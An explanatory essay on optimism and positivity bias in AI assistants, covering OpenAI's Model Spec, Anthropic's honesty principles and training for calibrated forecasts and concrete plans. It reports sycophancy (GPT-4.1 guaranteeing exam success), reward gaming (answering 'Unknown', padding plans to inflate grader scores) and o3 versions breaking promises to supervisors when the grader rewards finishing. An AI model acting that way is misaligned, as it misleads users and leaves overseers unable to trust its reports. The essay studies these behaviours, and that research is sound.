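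A model's disposition can also change from one version to the next. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026. Less than three weeks later, another update made its tone "more measured and grounded". Users can also choose a different base style and adjust the warmth. A researcher who measures a model's optimism therefore needs to record the date and settings as well as the model's name.

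### What OpenAI told its assistant

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A passage headed "Be rationally optimistic" calls for an assistant that is practical and reasonable but still hopeful. This optimism doesn't require "a cheerful spin", and the assistant shouldn't sugar-coat things. It should look for clear-headed ways to help, which may mean acknowledging difficulties, offering encouragement based on analysis, or suggesting steps.

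The passage gives the example of a user who has been drawing for some time and complains of still being bad at faces. OpenAI approves of an answer in which the assistant agrees that faces are hard, then suggests spending a few sessions on eyes alone, studying the proportions of the head, and working from photographs or a mirror. It rejects an answer in which the assistant bets that the user is better than they think, labeling it "Overly optimistic, and thus unhelpful".

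The rejected answer makes a bet without any basis, because the assistant hasn't seen the drawings, and it teaches the user nothing about how to improve. The approved answer corrects both faults but doesn't address the harder question of whether the user will ever be good at faces. A hospital director often asks that kind of question, such as how likely the unit is to fill its beds, and the example doesn't show how a hopeful assistant should choose the probability.

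The passage was clearer on this point in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) warned the assistant against giving false hope. By October, OpenAI had removed that warning from the passage and added the one about sugar-coating.

| Subject | April 2025 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General outlook | Hopeful and positive, but practical | Hopeful and positive, but practical |
| Technology | Not mentioned | A source of inspiration, because it has "consistently" created opportunities and abundance |
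| Warning | Don't give false hope or play down unpleasant information | Don't sugar-coat things or soften answers too much |

The two warnings overlap, but sugar-coating mostly concerns wording, while false hope concerns what the user ends up believing. "The unit has an 80% chance of success" is blunt, but it gives false hope if the real chance is 40%. Other parts of the document require the assistant to be truthful and objective, so OpenAI had not permitted it to invent the 80%.

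The passage was a default that applied until a user or developer explicitly overrode it. OpenAI let context alone override some other rules, such as the one on being clear and direct. Read literally, the document let a director turn off the optimism by asking for an assessment with no encouragement, but not just by writing in a sober style.

In the same version of the document, OpenAI tells the assistant to be "concrete, actionable, and pragmatic" when somebody wants advice, and to suggest specific things to do. In April, the company had also told it to avoid "shallow or generic statements" when being creative. If ChatGPT gave the director the upbeat plan from the first section, the plan's hopeful tone might follow OpenAI's instructions, but its lack of steps would not.

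### Do models follow the optimism rule?

OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it, so the wording is a poor guide to what an assistant will do. Ahmed and colleagues built SpecEval to measure the gap between developers' guidelines and how models behave. They used 118 statements from the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to test 16 models from six companies.

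For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations in which a model might break the rule, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. It then wrote prompts for each situation and rated how well they tested the rule. Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to cover the range of ratings. Three models then judged whether each answer followed the rule.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's guidelines 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. The paper gives GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's guidelines as 79% in the introduction but 74% in the results. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts to stress-test the rules, so these scores don't estimate how often models break them in ordinary use. Among the judges, Gemini was fairly lenient and GPT-4.1 fairly harsh.

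The paper's main example is about the optimism rule. A student who keeps failing and has finals the next week asks the model for a message that guarantees success as long as they stay hopeful. The student also asks it not to mention any steps they could take. GPT-4.1 wrote that success was "bound to come your way". Claude 3.5 Sonnet said it did not want to make unrealistic guarantees and recommended reviewing notes, sleeping enough and asking professors for help.

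Ahmed and colleagues count GPT-4.1's answer as a violation, but this is debatable because users could override the default optimism rule, and the student had explicitly asked for a guarantee without practical advice. The stronger objection is that the guarantee is false, which is a problem of honesty rather than tone. Claude's answer was more useful to a student with a week left, although it ignored half of the request.

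Of the three explanations, the example is closest to sycophancy, since GPT-4.1 told the student what the student wanted to hear. It isn't evidence of a fixed disposition, because the request was for unlimited optimism. A plain question, such as "I keep failing, will I pass next week?", would have been a better test for a fixed disposition.

In one of the paper's examples for the optimism rule, GPT-4.1 judged an answer it had written itself and failed it. A model can apparently produce false hope even though it can recognise it in a text. This gives the director a reason to ask a model to assess a finished plan in a separate conversation, without saying where the plan came from.

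### Anthropic's emphasis on honesty

SpecEval tested Claude against principles from 2023. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic puts more weight on honesty than on outlook. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and may put bad news kindly, but it should not flatter people or tell even the white lies that most people consider harmless. It should also be calibrated and volunteer information that the user would want.

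For a strategic plan, the last two requirements matter most. A plan can be too positive without containing a false sentence if it describes the demand for surgery at length but omits the shortage of anaesthetists. A duty to volunteer relevant information would prohibit that omission, which a rule against lying would allow. OpenAI's April warning against playing down unpleasant information had a similar purpose.

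Whether Anthropic's approach makes Claude's plans less optimistic is a separate question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were the only models with a negative Skew on OptimismBench, but Skew alone is not enough to tell whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, so this result doesn't show that the constitution made them less optimistic.

### The dispute over a hopeful default

A developer has reasons to want a hopeful assistant. Many people turn to one when they are stuck, and an answer that only lists obstacles may leave them stuck. The neuroscientist Kerstin Preuschoff's argument that optimism gets people to act applies here too. OpenAI also intends the optimism to lead to practical help, as it does in the drawing example. A model has to have some default, and OpenAI argues that writing defaults down makes a model more predictable and still leaves people free to change them.

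The sentence about technology is harder to defend. It describes an assistant that takes inspiration from past innovation, credits technology with having "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth", and tries to keep that momentum going. Technology has also done harm, and its rewards have been unevenly shared. Vauhini Vara criticised the sentence in The Atlantic in December 2025. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, a summary of the article, Vara noted that OpenAI had quietly added the sentence in September and that it seemed to conflict with the instruction to "assume an objective point of view".

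The dispute is mainly about the word "consistently". A person can be hopeful about drawing faces without holding any view of economic history, but the quoted sentence gives the assistant one, and it favours companies like OpenAI. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal rather than a goal for its models, but asking the assistant to strive to continue the momentum of technological progress seems to give it a mission anyway.

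Vara's opening anecdote doesn't show that the sentence had any effect. A relative sent her an email, apparently written with AI, that praised how thoughtfully she had balanced the benefits of AI in an interview where she had in fact been critical. But the email arrived in the summer, before the September update, and it is unclear which assistant the relative used. GPT-4 was also more optimistic than the public about human-level AI long before OpenAI wrote the sentence.

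Objectivity is also a less settled standard than the objection implies. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *ChatGPT’s Self-Serving Optimism* (2025), a notice about the article, reports that Vara drew on the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who compare objectivity to a contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts. An assistant can be objective in the sense of reporting both sides of a debate without being objective in the sense of giving accurate probabilities. The director needs to check for the second. If she asks whether scheduling software will shorten waiting times, she needs to know how often such software has done so elsewhere, which neither inspiration from the history of innovation nor a balanced list of pros and cons would tell her.

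A bias towards technology would make a model too confident about scheduling software but not about hiring two more nurses, whereas general optimism would make it too confident about both. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking the model to forecast the results of both kinds of project and comparing its forecasts with what happened.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of the detailed style guidance, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the style rules have gone. That guidance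 had included the default personality and its rational optimism, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what OpenAI wants from its newest models.

Two of the five values are relevant to positivity bias. Honesty now explicitly includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, which a forecast for a surgical unit usually requires. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and a director can't choose well between options if they all sound excellent. An update in August had already clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a plan's assumption that the anaesthetists will start in June.

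Another addition could either reduce the bias or increase it. This new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. An assistant with access to the director's budget from an earlier conversation can give less generic advice. If its stored memories also include her two years of championing the surgical unit, it can infer what she hopes to hear, even when she writes in a neutral tone and presents the plan as a colleague's.

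The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The drawing example from 2025 has the same weakness, because hardly anyone would prefer the empty compliment. A difficult case would be a director who asks for a final check of a plan after working on it for a year, the day before presenting it to the board, when it has perhaps a one-in-three chance of working.

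## Can models be trained to give concrete, falsifiable pathways?

Models can probably be trained to give concrete, falsifiable pathways, but nobody appears to have shown this for strategic plans. Training on real outcomes has made models' probabilities more accurate, and training on detailed checklists has produced research plans that experts mostly prefer. However, outcome rewards usually apply only to the final probability, not the steps behind it, and a checklist can reward a date or budget that the model made up. Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but hardly any of the 38 prompts in one test improved forecasts.

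### From a vague sentence to a pathway

A falsifiable pathway is a sequence of steps stated precisely enough, with dates and observable signs, that events could show it wrong. Suppose the hospital's plan contains the sentence "Surgery can grow by serving patients from the next county". An invented pathway for the same idea might look like this:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Early sign of trouble |
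| --- | --- | --- |
| Two anaesthetists sign contracts by 30 June 2027 | 80% | Fewer than four applicants by 31 March |
| The second operating theatre passes inspection by 31 December 2027 | 85% | No ventilation system on site by 31 August |
| The next county closes its joint-replacement unit by 30 June 2028 | 90% | Its hospital advertises for joint surgeons |
| Doctors there refer at least 30 patients a month by 31 December 2028 | 75% | Fewer than ten referrals in September |
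| The new unit covers its costs in 2029 | 70% | Costs per operation 10% over budget in March |

The pathway also needs a stopping condition. If only one anaesthetist has signed by 30 September 2027, the hospital drops the expansion and leases out the spare theatre.

Although each step is likely to succeed, the chance that the whole plan works as written is only 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.32, or about one in three. If the true chance of each step is five points lower, the product falls to 0.23. A positive bias too small to notice in a single step therefore makes the whole plan look more than a third likelier to work than it is.

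Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A standalone estimate of the chance of 30 referrals a month already includes the risk that the next county keeps its unit open, so multiplying by it would count that risk twice. The 32% is the chance of this exact sequence, and the unit might still succeed if the referrals arrive four months late.

The pathway also shows the director how her prospects change. Once the anaesthetists have signed and the theatre has passed inspection, the remaining steps have a combined chance of 47%. If the anaesthetists don't sign, the pathway fails, but the 80% forecast may still have been right.

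### Asking in a better way

Planners have several techniques for finding the weak points in a plan, all of which are easy to turn into prompts. In a premortem, they imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, for example because one anaesthetist left after four months. In backcasting, they start from the end state and work backwards, step by step, through what must have happened to reach it. They can also look up how similar projects went, or have somebody argue for the opposite choice, such as leasing out the theatre straight away.

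Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested versions of most of these on GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. The control prompt was a plain request for a probability. The table shows how some of the other 37 prompts changed the average Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

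| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the two harmful prompts differed from the control by more than chance would explain. A simpler analysis also found small benefits from the two prompts about similar cases and from one that told the model to step back. The premortem's 0.008 improvement is about what a forecaster gains by saying 61% instead of 60% for an event that happens.

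The premortem didn't lower the models' forecasts either. They averaged 46.9% with it and 45.3% without it, and no prompt moved the average by more than about three points. Two earlier results were similar. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's estimates by only 3.5 points, and better prompts hardly changed models' choices in the trendslop study.

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined prompts and added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. The combination closest to backcasting had no significant effect. For that combination, they asked the model to imagine looking back from a year ahead, once at a success and once at a failure, and to explain the chain of events behind each. They also asked for similar cases, pros and cons.

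One prompt written by expert human forecasters made the forecasts worse by 0.023. It had the model think of two or three related statements and estimate the odds of the event if each were true. A pathway depends on such conditional estimates, so asking for a pathway may also make forecasts worse, although this prompt didn't have the model link the statements into a chain.

These experiments measured the accuracy of a single probability, but a premortem is meant to find problems in a plan. If it reminds the director that the theatre needs an inspection, it has improved the plan even if the model's forecast stays the same. Nobody appears to have counted how many real problems such prompts uncover. The experiments also used models that are now two years old.

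The software around a model may matter more than the wording of the prompt. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 developers who had entered forecasting bots in a tournament. It concluded that when everybody uses a leading model, scaffolding, the software that runs searches and combines answers, makes a much larger difference. The bot that won the spring 2026 tournament searched several news and web services in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, according to its developer, though a survey can't prove that these features caused its success.

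### Rewarding forecasts by what happened

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model forecasts events whose results the researchers know but the model doesn't. Each forecast receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more common. The reward is usually the negative Brier score, because lower Brier scores indicate better forecasts.

The Brier score rewards honesty. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%:

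| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In general, the average score is (forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance). The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Many natural alternatives lack this property. For example, suppose the penalty were the absolute gap between forecast and result. If the true chance were 70%, an honest forecast would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

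A rater may prefer a plan with a stated 90% chance of success, but if that figure is too high, the Brier score penalizes it as much as an equally large underestimate.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a small open model this way on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each paired with news headlines from before the forecast. In a further run, they added 100,000 program-generated questions. They used each question only once to keep the model from memorizing the answers, and tested it on 1,265 later questions.

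| Forecaster | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Training and the combining of runs together closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

A proper score doesn't guarantee honest probabilities if the training algorithm distorts the score. With one standard algorithm, GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. One response described the chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event as "almost zero", but gave a forecast of exactly 0. Removing one calculation from the algorithm reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%.

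GRPO can distort forecasts because of how it scales rewards. It has the model answer each question several times, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the model answers 65% and 75%. If the event happens, the 75% answer scores better by 0.06. If it doesn't, the 65% answer scores better by 0.14. These margins balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.14 are both 0.042. Dividing by the spread makes the two margins equal. The 75% answer then comes out ahead 70% of the time and behind by the same amount 30% of the time, so training pushes the forecast towards 100%. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for questions with any number of possible answers, and show that the distortion can also flatten forecasts in some cases.

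Answering a yes/no question is very different from writing a plan, because whoever wrote the question has already thought of the event. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and had models produce both an answer and its probability.

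Experiments by Chandak and colleagues show how a reward can encourage evasion. Rewarding only correct answers led to badly calibrated probabilities. Rewarding only an adapted Brier score led the model to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time and assign that answer a probability near zero. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right. Under that score, an honest guess earns 0.01 on average and "Unknown" earns 0, so the model gains almost nothing by guessing. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raised the guess's average reward to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still earns the most on average by reporting its true confidence. A training method for plans would need something similar, because a model can avoid a penalty by writing a vague sentence about growth, just as it can by answering "Unknown".

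The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), forecast about as well as some much larger ones. Its predictions about events up to 2028 also became more consistent, by 44% on one measure, but that doesn't show they became more accurate.

Ye and colleagues come closest to training for a pathway that unfolds over time. They trained a model to search the news and forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, and rewarded every forecast. On questions from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer an equal chance would score 0.771. These scores are higher than Turtel and colleagues' because the questions often have several possible answers. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one.

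Ye and colleagues also separate two sources of error that a hospital director would want to tell apart. A model may miss the news that the next county has saved its joint-replacement unit, or it may find the news and still give the closure a 90% probability. Their training reduced both errors. *FutureWorld* (2026) shortens the wait for results by training on live questions as they resolve, and reports better forecasts after eight days.

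None of these rewards checks the explanation against what happened. In their larger run, Turtel and colleagues did deduct points for a missing explanation and could add some for a good one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can produce reasoning that only rationalises that outcome. If the hospital's unit succeeds because a rival went bankrupt, a forecast of success earns a high reward even if every step in the model's account was wrong.

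### How good have model forecasts become?

Leading AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals each season, where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

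| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and AI agents held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

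These results show what good systems can do, but they don't isolate the effect of outcome-based training, because the bots also differ in their models, searches and ways of combining answers. The questions are also easier to research than a hospital's. Typical examples, according to Metaculus, are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. News sites cover both topics, but they rarely cover a hospital's hiring of two anaesthetists.

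Some benchmarks also show the forecaster a market price. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark's market questions, finds that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the price it was shown. Matching superforecasters is still impressive, but a director has no market price to start from.

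### Rewarding plans by checklist

Developers can score a plan on the day the model writes it by using a checklist, which researchers call a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as the weighted sum of the points earned on each item. Under the six-part checklist from the section on concreteness, with equal weights, the vague paragraph about nurses would score 1/6 and the specific one 1. Training would then directly favour dates and budgets. A rubric specifies what a good answer contains, while the repairs for reward models described earlier (training pairs that discourage vagueness and a penalty on agreement) remove a fault from an existing score.

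The most careful test concerns research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and ten requirements from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write plans for the goals without seeing the requirements. An unchanged copy of the model graded each plan against the requirements and seven general guidelines, such as being specific, overlooking no flaws and using money and effort efficiently. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of the guidelines.

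In trials with a smaller model, scored by a stronger grader, plans met 29.7% of the requirements after training with both halves of the checklist, but only about 20% after training with either half alone. Training the smaller model to copy example plans reduced its score from 12.0% to 3.4%, because it picked up the examples' style and began to miss explicit requirements.

Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts compare the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes allotted to each comparison.

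| What the experts judged | Comparisons won by the trained model |
| --- | --- |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The overall score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The trained model did worse on the last two rows, which matter most for pathways. Its plans were more thorough, but experts found them slightly less clear to carry out and more complicated than necessary. The checklist included efficiency, but the grader was poor at judging it.

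The same weakness appeared during training. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the grader's scores. They used the version of the model from step 100. A developer who rewarded the hospital's plans for detail could likewise get plans with exact budgets for unnecessary tasks.

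Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' 73.4% for likely results is a prediction. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ratings of a model's ideas fell sharply once researchers carried them out.

The choice of checklist items is another weak point. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, note that if the question and the requirements come from the same part of a paper, a model can score by paraphrasing the question. They draw the question from a paper's goal and background, and the requirements from its method and experiments. By their measure, requirements leaked in 3.7% of cases, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets. If a request for a hospital plan mentions a shortage of anaesthetists, the checklist should cover how the plan would fill the posts, not whether it mentions the shortage.

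### Where these rewards fall short

A checklist makes claims more precise, which also makes them more likely to be wrong. The hospital may have a 95% chance of hiring two anaesthetists eventually but only an 80% chance of hiring them by 30 June. A reward for accuracy alone would favour the claim without a date, while a reward for detail alone would favour the claim with a date, even if the date was unrealistic. Training could combine the two methods by using the checklist to require a date and a probability for each step, and later using the Brier score to grade that probability.

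However, the model should not choose which steps are scored. The Brier score is proper, meaning that it rewards honest forecasts on a given question, but it does not reward choosing useful questions. An honest forecast of 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21, while an honest forecast of 99% has one of about 0.01, and lower scores are better. A model could therefore improve its average score by filling a plan with near-certainties, such as the hospital still having a car park in 2028.

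Many steps would never produce a result. In the pathway above, the first four steps have only a 46% chance of all happening, so in most cases nobody would learn whether the unit could have covered its costs. Directors also tend to cancel the plans with the worst prospects, so the projects that do produce results are unusually good, and a model that learns only from them may be too hopeful about the rest.

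Long-range forecasts are also hard to train on. A forecast about 2031 can't be rewarded until 2031, when developers will have replaced the model several times. They can train on old projects instead, but only on ones whose results weren't already in the model's training data. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

A model may also learto produce whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders prefer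 finishing the task. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often, though the strength of the trend varied.

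A checklist for strategic plans would create a similar conflict. If a grader rewards budgets and the model has no basis for one, inventing a figure such as $240,000 would score better than honestly saying that the hospital must get a quotation. However, Højmark and colleagues didn't test plans, and the versions of o3 they studied are not the one that OpenAI released.

Scores based on actual outcomes are harder to game than a grader's judgment, but a model can still exploit answers leaked in the questions. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer in their wording, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on questions with these leaks left in made the forecasts worse.

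### Has anybody tried this on strategy or scenarios?

Neither kind of training has been reliably tested on strategic plans or scenarios. Goel and colleagues suggest that rubrics might improve planning more generally, from holidays to high-stakes decisions, but leave this to future work.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) claims to have trained a model for military planning, including preference training on 12,340 expert comparisons of strategic plans. Its numbers are hard to believe. It puts the training data at 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) but says the first phase processed more than 2 trillion, which would mean going through the same text about a thousand times. The model's high ratings from an expert panel are not usable evidence. Even if they were, they would measure how much officers liked the plans rather than whether the plans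 worked.

Work on scenarios has mostly used prompting or other software rather than training. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes having one language model play a panel of experts who judge how developments affect one another. A formal procedure then keeps the consistent combinations of developments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends linking scenarios to forecasts through conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy. A pathway consists of such questions, but the paper offers this method as a recommendation and does not test it.

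The best comparison of scenarios with later events doesn't involve a language model. The planning program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, which found the three wars, also produced scenarios for shipping routes, starting from their state on 1 January 2021. Its scenarios for the Suez Canal included both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. They missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, which a manufacturer would have most wanted to know about. Each scenario is a chain of events, so a planner can watch for the next event, but the program doesn't assign probabilities and the planner would have to get those from a forecaster.
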